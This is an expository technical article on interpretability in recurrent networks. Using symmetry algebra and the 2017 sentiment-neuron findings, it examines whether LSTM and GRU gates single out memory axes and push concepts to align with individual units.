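# Why gated recurrent networks may give single units a readable meaning

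## Gated recurrent networks and the suggestion made in 2017

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a text, one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps as a list of numbers. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which was the usual tool for modelling language for several years. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers who looked inside LSTMs found single numbers that tracked properties a person can name, such as whether the text was inside quotation marks, whether a product review was favourable, or whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Nobody had designed the networks to store each of these properties in a single number.

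Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), the OpenAI researchers who found the number that followed the tone of reviews, offered a possible reason in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. An LSTM's gates multiply each number in its memory separately, and they suggested that this might push a concept to line up with one number instead of spreading over many. They made the suggestion in one sentence of their discussion and immediately followed it with a possible counterexample.

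### Three update rules

The state of a recurrent network after step t is a vector hₜ, and each coordinate of that vector is a unit. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi note in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) that the literature also uses the terms "neuron", "feature" and "expert". At every step the network computes a new state from the old one and the input symbol xₜ, a character, byte or word in vector form. In a language model, a further matrix converts the new state into a probability for each possible next symbol. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the symbol that actually comes next.

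Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set three common update rules side by side. Leaving out constant terms, the plain one is

```
hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)
```

where W and U are matrices of learned weights. Multiplying by U mixes the units: the new value of unit 7 can depend on the old value of every other unit. The function tanh then squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. It works elementwise, that is, on each coordinate separately, without mixing.

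This rule rewrites the entire state at every step, which makes it hard to hold on to anything for long. Training suffers too. The error signal has to travel backwards through the same matrix and the same squashing once per step, and over many steps it tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to get around this. It keeps two vectors, a cell state c that carries the memory forward and a hidden state h that the rest of the network sees, and it controls both with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies with a signal, to let the signal through or block it. The full update is

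```
i = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)      input gate
f = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)      forget gate
o = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁)      output gate
g = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁)   proposal

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g
hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

Here σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector g contains the proposed new values for the memory. The input gate sets how much of g enters the memory, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate sets how much of the memory shows in h. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) explain in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* that an output gate lets a cell hold something that is useless for the present prediction but may matter later.

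Each memory cell has its own three gates. The forget gate of cell 7 acts only on cell 7, and the cells influence one another only through h, which the network uses to compute the next gates and the next proposal. Suppose cell 7 starts at 0. At an opening quotation mark, its input gate goes to 1 and the proposal is 1, so the cell goes to 1. During the quotation, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the cell keeps its value however long the quotation lasts. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell. Karpathy and colleagues called it a simple exercise to write such weights by hand. It was not known whether training on real text would produce them, but the team found trained cells that tracked quotations and line lengths in much this way.

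The first LSTM had only two gates, and Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, according to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018).

Repeatedly substituting the formula for c into itself shows that the cell state is a weighted sum of all the earlier proposals, with weights that the gates set separately for each coordinate. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) builds on this reading. In its experiments, removing the gates could hurt performance severely, while replacing the recurrent proposal with a simple linear function of the current input hurt it little or not at all. An explanation of readable units based on the gates therefore at least concerns the part of the network that contributes most to performance.

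The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes do with two gates and a single vector:

```
r = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)            reset gate
z = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)            update gate
h̃ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(r ⊙ hₜ₋₁))   candidate

hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + z ⊙ h̃
```

The update gate sets how far each unit moves from its old value toward the candidate, so it does the job of both the input and forget gates in an LSTM. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Because each unit has its own pair of gates, each can learn its own time scale. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which introduced the design, already makes this point. The sign convention for the update gate, z, varies between papers. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), for example, z multiplies the old state,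 so a high z means that the unit keeps more of its old value.

### The transformer's residual stream and its neurons

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such step-by-step update. It passes each position of a text through a stack of layers, and along the stack runs one vector per position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a matrix, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLP blocks, work on one position at a time:

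```
x ← x + φ(x W_in) W_out
```

where φ is an elementwise nonlinear function. The coordinates of φ(x W_in) are the MLP neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put their typical number at four times the dimensions of the stream, and trace the design of the stream back to LSTMs, among others. The kinship is easy to see in the equations, since an LSTM with every forget gate held at 1 would also only ever add to its memory.

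### What it means for a unit to carry a concept

We can draw the state of a two-unit network as a point, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis. A concept is then the direction in which the point moves when the concept is present. If concept A moves the point to (1, 0) and concept B moves it to (0, 1), each concept is axis-aligned, meaning that its direction lies along the axis of one unit. Someone can then tell whether A is present by watching unit 1 alone.

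Now suppose A moves the point to (0.7, 0.7) and B moves it to (0.7, −0.7). Unit 1 is 0.7 in both cases, so its value alone doesn't distinguish A from B. No information is lost, because the sum of the two units is nonzero only for A and their difference is nonzero only for B. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the two arrangements their classic names. A local code uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In practice, researchers also call a code local if it represents a concept with a few units.

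Turning the paper by 45 degrees converts one arrangement into the other. Whether this affects the network depends on the next operation. If that operation is a matrix, its weights can be adjusted to match the turn and the network behaves exactly as before, so the choice of axes doesn't matter. It does matter for an elementwise function, because the result depends on where the axes lie. For example, the function that sets negative numbers to zero sends the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the paper is turned by 45 degrees first, the same point sits at about (1.4, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and turning the paper back returns the point to (1, −1). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say there is a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes the axes special in this way. The training procedure can also treat the axes specially.

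MLP neurons have a privileged basis by this test. The residual stream should not have one, because every layer reads it through a matrix. Yet in trained transformers, some coordinates of the stream are special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, because it rescales its adjustments dimension by dimension.

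Two units provide only two axes, so a third concept, C, cannot have an axis of its own. All three concepts can still be represented by directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. This causes interference, since unit 1 now has the value −0.5 whenever B is present and A is not. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap, is called superposition. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, small networks had to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, so that two seldom occurred together, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. Superposition requires at least one unit to respond to several concepts, but a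 unit can also do this without superposition, as in the distributed code formed by the two diagonal directions above.

### The puzzle, and what the 2017 paper offered

LSTMs had units that a person could label, although nothing in their training objective favours such units. Training rewards a language model only for good predictions, and the matrix that produces them can use sentiment as easily when it is spread across several units as when it is held in one. There is even reason to expect meanings to be spread across units, because similar things then have similar patterns. As Hinton and colleagues explained, whatever the network learns about chimpanzees therefore carries over automatically to gorillas.

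This looked stranger next to large transformers, where neurons with a clear meaning seemed rare even in the MLP blocks, whose axes are privileged. That contrast has since weakened to a difference of degree. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks trained to break activations down into more readable parts.

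Radford and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews for about a month. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final cell state, passed through tanh, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier had a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and it relied on surprisingly few units. They found that one unit held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

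In their discussion, they called it an open question why the model recovered sentiment in such a "precise, disentangled, interpretable, and manipulable way", and suggested two possible reasons. Sentiment is such an important part of a review that it probably helps a great deal in predicting the text. The LSTM's update equation could also play a role, because the elementwise operation of the gates "may encourage axis-aligned representations". They described their own unit as a scaled-up case of the cells reported by Karpathy and colleagues.

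Sentiment helps predict the next byte, which explains why a network would keep track of it. This does not explain why the network would store it in one unit, because a direction spread across several units would predict the next byte just as well. Only the remark about gates concerns where sentiment is stored, so it is worth checking separately.

One detail of the architecture complicates the remark. The 2017 network was a multiplicative LSTM, the variant that Krause and colleagues had introduced the year before. It first computes an intermediate vector

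```
m = (W₅xₜ) ⊙ (U₅hₜ₋₁)
```

and uses m in place of hₜ₋₁ in the formulas for the gates and the proposal. The purpose is to let each input symbol have its own transition from one state to the next. The sentiment unit therefore arose in a network with one more elementwise product than an ordinary LSTM has, and this product is not a gate, since nothing confines its factors to the range from 0 to 1. The quotation and line-length cells came from ordinary LSTMs, so readable units do not in general depend on the extra product. Whether the sentiment unit did is unknown.

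### The word2vec counterexample

Directly after the remark about gates, Radford and colleagues added that models such as word2vec also have small sets of dimensions strongly related to particular tasks. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it, and has no gates or memory. If its dimensions also specialise, gates cannot be necessary for specialisation.

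The evidence for this comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). They trained a small network on 50-dimensional word vectors for each of several tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or recognising names, then set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the network's confidence in the right answer fell. With word2vec vectors, some dimensions clearly mattered more than others. Dimension 34 was important both for parts of speech and for splitting sentences into phrases, and dimensions 4 and 31 were both important for names, prefixes and suffixes.

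This is much weaker evidence than a sentiment unit, because a dimension that several tasks share need not have a meaning. The networks trained on top of the vectors also accounted for part of the concentration, since importance spread more evenly over the dimensions when Li and colleagues trained those networks with dropout, which disables inputs at random. With GloVe, another set of word vectors, one dimension dominated almost every task and seemed to track word frequency. Performance did not drop when they removed it and the next dominant dimension and trained again. Elhage and colleagues go further and argue that it makes no sense to analyse the axes of word embeddings, since one could apply a random invertible matrix to the vectors, undo it in the following weights and have an identical model with entirely different dimensions. Some dimensions will matter more than others by chance even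 in an arbitrary basis, and to rule this out one would have to zero random directions as well as the original dimensions. The word2vec result therefore weakens the explanation by gates but does not refute it.

### Three claims in one sentence

Writers sometimes cite the small hidden sizes of these LSTMs as a further reason, alongside the gates, but this was a later addition to the argument. Radford and colleagues instead stressed that such features appear given enough capacity, data and computing time. In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the result, they expected the effect in "certain large neural networks". Superposition does not support the small-size explanation either, since representing the same number of concepts with fewer units should mean more crowding.

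The remark about gates contains three claims. The first is that the axes of an LSTM's memory are special, meaning there is no rotation of the memory that the surrounding weights can absorb, and this can be proved or disproved with algebra.

Concepts must also line up with those axes. Elhage and colleagues state that a privileged basis does not guarantee this and that features often fail to align with one. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether they do, and the measured match has to be better than the match after a random rotation of the same space. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* and found that the original axes did better than random rotations, though much worse than the best possible rotation. Such a test can show that an axis recurs in independently trained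 systems or that it matches a property a person can name, and they distinguish the two. An axis could in principle recur in every system without matching any nameable property, so recurrence alone would not explain a sentiment unit.

Finally, the suggestion requires gating to be the cause. The plain recurrent network already applies tanh to each unit separately, and the MLP block has its own elementwise function, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). An LSTM's individual units could therefore represent concepts for reasons unrelated to its gates. A direct test would be to train two networks with the same size, data and optimiser, one with gates and one without, and search both for readable units in the same way. Radford and colleagues compared a multiplicative LSTM with a standard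 LSTM of equal hidden size, but both have gates, and the comparison covered only how fast and how well each learned to predict.

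## Working out which axes the equations single out

An LSTM's equations alone determine whether the axes of its memory are special, so one can find out without training a network. To do this, one changes the coordinates of the internal vector and checks whether the surrounding weights can be adjusted to keep the network's output the same.

To test whether a network's equations single out particular axes, we replace its internal vector s with Qs, where Q is a matrix that can be undone by another matrix, Q⁻¹. Q may rotate, mirror, stretch or shear the space. We then add a factor Q⁻¹ to every matrix that reads s, so that its output is unchanged, and a factor Q to every matrix that writes to s. The network's predictions stay the same, but its equations may no longer have their original form, because an operation that treated each unit separately may now mix units. If the form survives, the architecture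 does not distinguish the old axes from the new ones. The fewer matrices Q preserve the form, the more strongly the equations single out the original axes.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices one can move from the input side to the output side of several common elementwise functions. Any invertible matrix can move through a function that leaves its input unchanged, but only matrices that reorder the units can move through the sigmoid σ, which the LSTM uses for its gates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that in a recurrent network, Q must also be the same at every step because the weights are.

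### Linear networks and the residual stream

The simplest case is a recurrent network with no squashing function, where y is the output:

```
sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ
yₜ = C sₜ
```

Writing s' for Qs gives

```
s'ₜ = (Q A Q⁻¹) s'ₜ₋₁ + (Q B) xₜ
yₜ  = (C Q⁻¹) s'ₜ
```

Each bracket is an ordinary matrix, so this is still a linear recurrent network, whatever Q is. Its equations give no reason to look at unit 7 rather than at a random direction. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag contrast this freedom to choose Q, known from linear systems theory, with their own result on nonlinear networks.

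A transformer's residual stream behaves in the same way if one leaves out normalisation. The formula for the MLP block in the previous section has x as a row, so Q multiplies it from the right:

```
xQ + φ(xQ · Q⁻¹ W_in) W_out Q = (x + φ(x W_in) W_out) Q
```

Q and Q⁻¹ cancel before the elementwise function φ acts, so the residual stream's axes can be changed freely without changing those of the MLP neurons. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so the same cancellation works there. Elhage and colleagues used this argument in 2021 to conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, and that it therefore makes little sense to treat its individual coordinates as neurons. The queries, keys and values inside an attention layer have no privileged basis either.

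Real transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The divisor depends only on the vector's length. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying one before or after the division gives the same result. This is not true of a general invertible matrix, as *DOTResize* (2025) notes. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can rotate the stream of an entire RMSNorm transformer in this way without changing its output. They then rotated the signal so that its least important directions came last and cut those off. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for.

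The gains restrict which rotations are possible, because they scale each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are kept as separate parameters, and no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer, then reordering and sign flips are the only coordinate changes that preserve the function. Coordinates with equal gains in every layer could still rotate among themselves, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the restriction by multiplying the gains into the matrix applied to the normalised vector, which preserves the function and allows all rotations again.

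Whether the stream has special axes depends partly on whether one considers the finished function or its training. The axes seem arbitrary in the finished function, since one can remove the gains after training without changing what the model computes. The same does not hold during training, because the gains are then separate parameters and the Adam optimiser treats coordinates separately.

LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. That is one direction, not a set of axes, and Ashkboos and colleagues can also fold the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

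### What tanh rules out

In the plain recurrent network, the new state is tanh(z), with z = W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁. After the change of coordinates it becomes Q tanh(z), and for the form to survive, this has to be the tanh of something again. With two units, each new unit must satisfy

```
tanh(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁ tanh(z₁) + b₂ tanh(z₂)
```

for all z₁ and z₂, where the b's are a row of Q and the a's come from the adjusted weights. On the right, changing z₁ has the same effect whatever z₂ is. On the left, if neither a₁ nor a₂ is zero, a very large z₂ pushes tanh to its ceiling, where z₁ hardly makes a difference. The two sides can only agree if each new unit depends on a single old one.

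That leaves tanh(az) = b tanh(z). For large z, the left side approaches 1 or −1 and the right side approaches b, so b is 1 or −1. Near zero the slopes must match, so a equals b. Q can therefore only reorder the units and flip their signs. For two units this allows eight matrices. In the picture from the previous section, one can turn the paper by 90 degrees but not by 45. For n units there are 2ⁿ·n! such matrices, but however large n is, none of them is a small rotation.

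Albertini and Sontag proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, if two tanh networks of this kind give the same outputs for all inputs, they have the same number of units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. For these weights, networks that behave identically are therefore always related by a change of coordinates. The theorem also covers networks in which each unit keeps a fixed share of its old value, which amounts to a forget gate with a constant value.

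Godfrey and colleagues tested this sort of algebra on a small image classifier that uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and allows reordering and positive rescaling. They applied either an allowed matrix or a random rotation at one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Retraining recovered much more of the lost accuracy after an allowed matrix than after a rotation.

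Reordering units also matters when combining networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, wanted to average the weights of recurrent networks trained on different robots' data. Plain averaging can fail because unit 7 in one network may have the same function as unit 203 in another, so they first had to match the units consistently across time steps as well as between layers.

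### What a forget gate adds by itself

To see what gating contributes, take a memory with a forget gate and no tanh:

```
cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + B xₜ
```

Multiplying by f elementwise is the same as multiplying by diag(f), the matrix with the gate values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In new coordinates, with c' = Qc, the update is

```
c'ₜ = Q diag(f) Q⁻¹ c'ₜ₋₁ + (Q B) xₜ
```

The second term is harmless. The first is still a forget gate only if Q·diag(f)·Q⁻¹ is diagonal, and it has to be diagonal for every f that the gate can produce. Suppose f is (1, 0), so that the network keeps cell 1 and clears cell 2. If Q turns the plane by 45 degrees, then

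```
Q diag(1, 0) Q⁻¹ =  [ 0.5  0.5 ]
                    [ 0.5  0.5 ]
```

Each new cell would have to take half of its own old value and half of its neighbour's. A gate that acts on one cell at a time cannot do that.

Multiplying by diag(f) scales each axis by its own factor. If the factors all differ, the axes are the only directions that it does not turn. Changing coordinates with Q sends these directions to new ones, which must also lie along axes if the new matrix is to be diagonal. Q can therefore only reorder the cells and rescale each of them by any nonzero number. So a per-unit forget gate fixes the axes of the memory even without tanh.

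Sweeney's result on RMSNorm gains rests on the same algebra, but those gains are constant once training ends, so one can multiply them into the next matrix. The forget gate's values change at every step depending on the text, so no fixed matrix can absorb them.

Now let f be (0.5, 0.5). Then diag(f) is just the number 0.5 times the identity matrix, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, and any change of coordinates will do. If this held at every step, in other words if a single gate controlled the entire memory, the update would be

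```
cₜ = f cₜ₋₁ + B xₜ      (f is one number)
```

and every invertible Q would pass. This network still has multiplicative gating. It can hold a memory for a hundred steps and clear it at a closing quotation mark, and f can depend on the memory itself through a row of weights that absorbs Q⁻¹. What it cannot do is clear one cell and keep another. RMSNorm offers a parallel: in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the normalisation has one gain for the entire vector instead of one per coordinate, and it passes every rotation without any folding.

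In an intermediate case, cells share gates in blocks of 64. Q can then mix cells within a block but not across blocks, because the gating differs only between blocks. Some recent recurrent models use one gate for many units, and by this argument the gate does not single out individual memory coordinates within the group.

Multiplication by a full matrix does not fix axes either. Krause and colleagues describe a recurrent network with a separate transition matrix W for each possible input symbol. Without a squashing function, replacing each W with QWQ⁻¹ would give another network of the same kind. So it matters more that each unit has its own gate than that gates multiply. The remark in the 2017 sentiment paper correctly emphasizes the elementwise operation of the gates rather than gating in general.

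### The complete LSTM and GRU

In the LSTM, the forget gate limits Q to reordering and rescaling. The tanh in the formula for the hidden state, hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ), then limits the scaling factors to 1 and −1. One still has to check that the remaining changes work in the other formulas.

Reordering an LSTM's units leaves its behavior unchanged, as long as the same reordering applies everywhere. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move together: the rows of all eight weight matrices, the constant terms, the columns of the four matrices that take the old hidden state as input, and the columns of whatever takes the LSTM's output as input. A sign flip has to come from the proposal g, because a gate is always positive and flipping the gate's own input would turn "keep" into "forget". Flipping the weights into unit 7 of g reverses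 the sign of that value, and the cell and the hidden state change sign with it. The matrices that take the hidden state as input then undo the flip. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) deliberately uses this arrangement, with gates that stay the same while the cells change sign, so that mirroring the input pose mirrors the output.

The result is the same for the GRU. Its update gate multiplies the old state by 1 − z, unit by unit, so the only changes of basis that preserve the form of the equations are reordering and rescaling the units. The tanh in the candidate restricts the rescaling to sign flips.

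| Network and vector | Changes of coordinates that keep the form | What fixes the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrent network, state | any invertible Q | nothing |
| Transformer without normalisation, residual stream | any invertible Q | nothing |
| Transformer with RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights, residual stream | rotations and reflections* | nothing |
| Transformer with RMSNorm, separate gains, residual stream | reordering and sign flips* | gains that differ between coordinates |
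| Memory with one forget gate for all units, no tanh | any invertible Q | nothing |
| Memory with a forget gate per unit, no tanh | reordering and rescaling | the gates |
| Plain tanh network, hidden state | reordering and sign flips | tanh |
| LSTM, cell state and hidden state | reordering and sign flips | gates and tanh |
| GRU, hidden state | reordering and sign flips | gates and tanh |
| Transformer, MLP neurons with the function GELU | reordering | GELU |

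*Leaving aside a change of scale common to all coordinates.

The last row comes from a calculation by Godfrey and colleagues. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use.

For the LSTM and GRU, the table covers only changes of coordinates, so it is weaker than the theorem of Albertini and Sontag, whose networks have no moving gates. It is still enough to confirm the first of the three claims in the 2017 remark for an LSTM, because that claim was only that the surrounding weights cannot absorb a rotation of the memory.

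### The extra product in the sentiment model

The multiplicative LSTM with the sentiment unit adds one elementwise product to the standard LSTM. In Krause and colleagues' design, the matrices U₁ to U₄ multiply the intermediate vector m = (W₅xₜ) ⊙ (U₅hₜ₋₁) instead of hₜ₋₁, while the formulas for cₜ and hₜ stay the same.

Suppose the coordinates of the memory change, so that h becomes Qh for some invertible matrix Q. Inside the network, U₅ is the only matrix that multiplies h, so replacing it with U₅Q⁻¹ leaves the intermediate vector m and every formula that uses it unchanged. The restrictions on Q therefore come from the formulas for cₜ and hₜ, as in an ordinary LSTM, and not from the extra product.

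The product does single out axes of its own, those of m. By the same reasoning as for the forget gate, one can reorder the coordinates of m, and one can rescale them, for instance by doubling a row of W₅ and halving the matching columns of U₁ to U₄. One cannot rotate them. But m is not where the memory is. To see how the product looks from the memory's side, put m into the formula for the proposal:

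```
U₄m = U₄ diag(W₅xₜ) U₅ hₜ₋₁
```

The diagonal matrix sits between two dense ones, an arrangement that Krause and colleagues describe as a source of flexibility. U₅ mixes the units of h before the diagonal matrix multiplies them, and U₄ mixes the results again afterwards. The forget gate, in contrast, multiplies the old cell state with no matrix on either side.

Radford and colleagues read their features from the cell state c, and the sentiment unit is one of its coordinates. The operations that single out the axes of c are common to all LSTMs. The algebra therefore rules out the simplest objection based on the model's unusual architecture, that its extra product fixed those axes. The extra product may still have affected what the network learned, which the algebra cannot rule out.

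### How far this gets the explanation

The plain tanh network and the LSTM have the same entry in the table, so this argument cannot show that gating causes readable units.

The table doesn't show how strongly each network distinguishes the axes. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, tanh departs from a straight line by at most about a third of a percent. A plain network that keeps its values that small is nearly linear, and at each step a rotated copy would compute almost the same thing. *Contravariance Theory* allows for such cases, in which a tanh network's weights may remain uniquely determined in principle while some changes to them have very little effect on the output. A forget gate multiplies large and small values by the same factor, so it distinguishes the axes just as sharply when the values are small. But gates distinguish the axes only when they differ between cells, so they do little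 if nearly all of them stay close to 1. Finding out which effect is stronger would require measuring the range of values and gates in a trained network.

The other gap is that an axis the equations single out need not correspond to a single concept. If cell 7 of an LSTM tracks sentiment, adding a copy of it with the same incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights of both leaves the predictions unchanged, but sentiment now occupies two cells. Repeating this could spread sentiment across a hundred cells. Albertini and Sontag must rule out such duplicates by assuming that no two units have the same input weights up to sign. An LSTM can also write concept A to two cells with equal signs and concept B to the same two cells with opposite signs, which is the diagonal code from the previous section. In both cases, the equations still single out the cell axes as they do in any other LSTM.

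The calculation of permitted matrices shows only that the axes differ from other directions, not that features align with them. The usual term, "privileged basis", blurs this distinction, because Elhage and colleagues defined it in 2021 by saying that the architecture "encourages" features to align with the axes. MLP neurons with GELU permit even fewer changes of coordinates than an LSTM's cells do, yet the same researchers found most of these neurons hard to interpret.

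Some evidence from image networks links special axes to nameable concepts. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of units in a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that matched a human concept. The share fell when they rotated the layer's output, but not in versions of the network without an elementwise function at that point. They offered this as a possible justification for studying single units, but only in layers with suitable activation functions.

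Their other experiments suggest that the match is incomplete. They joined the first half of one trained image network to the second half of another, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale units. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points, so units in separately trained networks correspond to some extent. But accuracy was clearly higher when the connecting layer could mix units freely, which means that part of what the two networks had in common was not lined up with single units in both.

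## Why a forget gate can reward one concept per unit

An LSTM's equations single out the axes of its memory, but concepts will line up with those axes only if training favours networks in which they do. Training may favour such networks because the forget gate erases memory cell by cell, so it can erase one concept and keep another only if the two occupy different cells.

### Erasing one of two concepts

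Take a memory with two cells and two concepts whose current values are a and b. Suppose the network stores a along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and b along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. The cells then contain

```
c₁ = (a + b)/√2
c₂ = (a − b)/√2
```

Later weights can recover a by adding the two cells and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting them and dividing by √2. Now let the forget gates multiply the cells by f₁ and f₂. The same weights then give

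```
reading of a = ((f₁ + f₂) a + (f₁ − f₂) b) / 2
reading of b = ((f₁ − f₂) a + (f₁ + f₂) b) / 2
```

If a network stores concepts a and b across two cells as a + b and a − b, it can read a as half the cells' sum and b as half their difference. To keep a at full strength, the forget gates f₁ and f₂ must sum to 2. No gate can exceed 1, so both must be 1, which also keeps b at full strength. With the gates at (1, 0), both readings become (a + b)/2, and no later operation can tell the two concepts apart. If the network instead stores a in cell 1 and b in cell 2, gates of (1, 0) keep a and erase b completely.

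Only the erasing depends on the axes. The network uses a matrix to read a and b, so it can read them from any direction when computing what to erase.

A concept can also be slightly off its axis. If both concepts are turned by an angle θ, gates of (1, 0) change the reading of a to

```
cos²θ · a − sinθ cosθ · b
```

At 10 degrees, 97% of a remains, along with 17% of b. One such error may not matter, but the errors accumulate if a stays in memory while many values of b are stored and erased. Each value leaves a residue in cell 1 that the gate cannot clear without also clearing a. If the values of b have random signs, the residues grow with the square root of their number, so after a hundred erasures the reading of a contains noise about 1.7 times the size of a typical b. If this noise makes predictions worse, training can improve them by turning a toward its axis, which reduces the noise.

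The output gate also multiplies each cell separately. Leaving the tanh aside, the network can output a without b at a given step only if they are in different cells. This restriction matters less than the one on forgetting, since a concept left out of the output is still in memory at the next step.

### Other ways to erase

Alignment makes b easier to erase, but it is not required, because the network can also leave both forget gates at 1 and write −b into the memory through the input gate and the proposal. In the diagonal code, this means subtracting b/√2 from cell 1 and adding b/√2 to cell 2.

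How much easier it is to clear a stored value b with a forget gate than by subtraction depends on the concept. To subtract b, the network must work out its current value from the hidden state, which shows the memory only after the tanh and the output gate have acted on it. A forget gate at 0 clears any value without this step. Subtraction is easy for a flag that is always 0 or 1, such as one that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks, because the closing mark can always trigger the same −1. It takes more precision when a quantity has many possible values.

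Experiments in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* give some idea of how much an LSTM needs to subtract stored values. The most restricted variant that kept its gates computed both the gates and the proposal from the current input alone, so it could not look up a stored value in order to subtract it. The variants were tested on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, and compared by perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word (lower is better). A medium-sized version of the restricted variant had a perplexity of 83.3, against 83.9 for the full LSTM. A larger version did somewhat worse than the full LSTM, at 82.9 against 78.8. Removing the gates instead raised perplexity to 140.9 for the medium network and 126.1 for the larger one. Language models can evidently do fairly well without subtracting stored values,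 although ordinary LSTMs may still do it. The experiments did not test whether the variants had readable units.

Another limit is that the forget gate rewards one concept per unit only when each concept has its own schedule for entering and leaving the memory. If a and b always enter and leave together, f₁ and f₂ can be equal at every step, and the diagonal code works as well as giving each concept its own unit. A group of concepts with the same schedule can share a group of cells in any mixture.

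### Which concepts should get their own units

This suggests that a concept should tend to get its own unit if the network has to keep it for many steps while erasing other information, then erase it when other information may have to stay. For example, the network has to remember that it is inside a quotation through many words and commas, then erase this at the closing mark. It also has to remember the sentiment of a review for longer than most of what it reads.

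The argument gives no reason for a concept that matters only for the next word or two to have its own unit. The cells that carry it can clear nearly everything at each step, which works equally well whether the cells mix concepts or store them separately. Such a concept may still have its own unit, but selective forgetting would not be the cause.

The best-known readable units fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. Researchers found several of them by colouring text according to a cell's value, and this makes a cell that stays on for a whole quotation much easier to notice than one that switches on and off often. A better test is to compare how a single network stores the same property over long and short distances, which is possible for grammatical number.

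### How long trained cells remember

The mechanism requires forget gates that behave differently from cell to cell. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate in their character-level networks was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their cells added up their inputs and lost very little. No forget gate was nearly closed all the time, so every cell used some memory. No output gate permanently showed or hid its cell, either.

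Integrators, the cells whose forget gates are always at 1, only partly support the argument. Their gates differ from those of cells that forget, so a concept in an integrator should stay out of those cells. But two integrators can hold two concepts along the diagonals, with each concept spread across both cells, without any loss. Selective forgetting therefore gives no reason for each integrator to hold its own concept.

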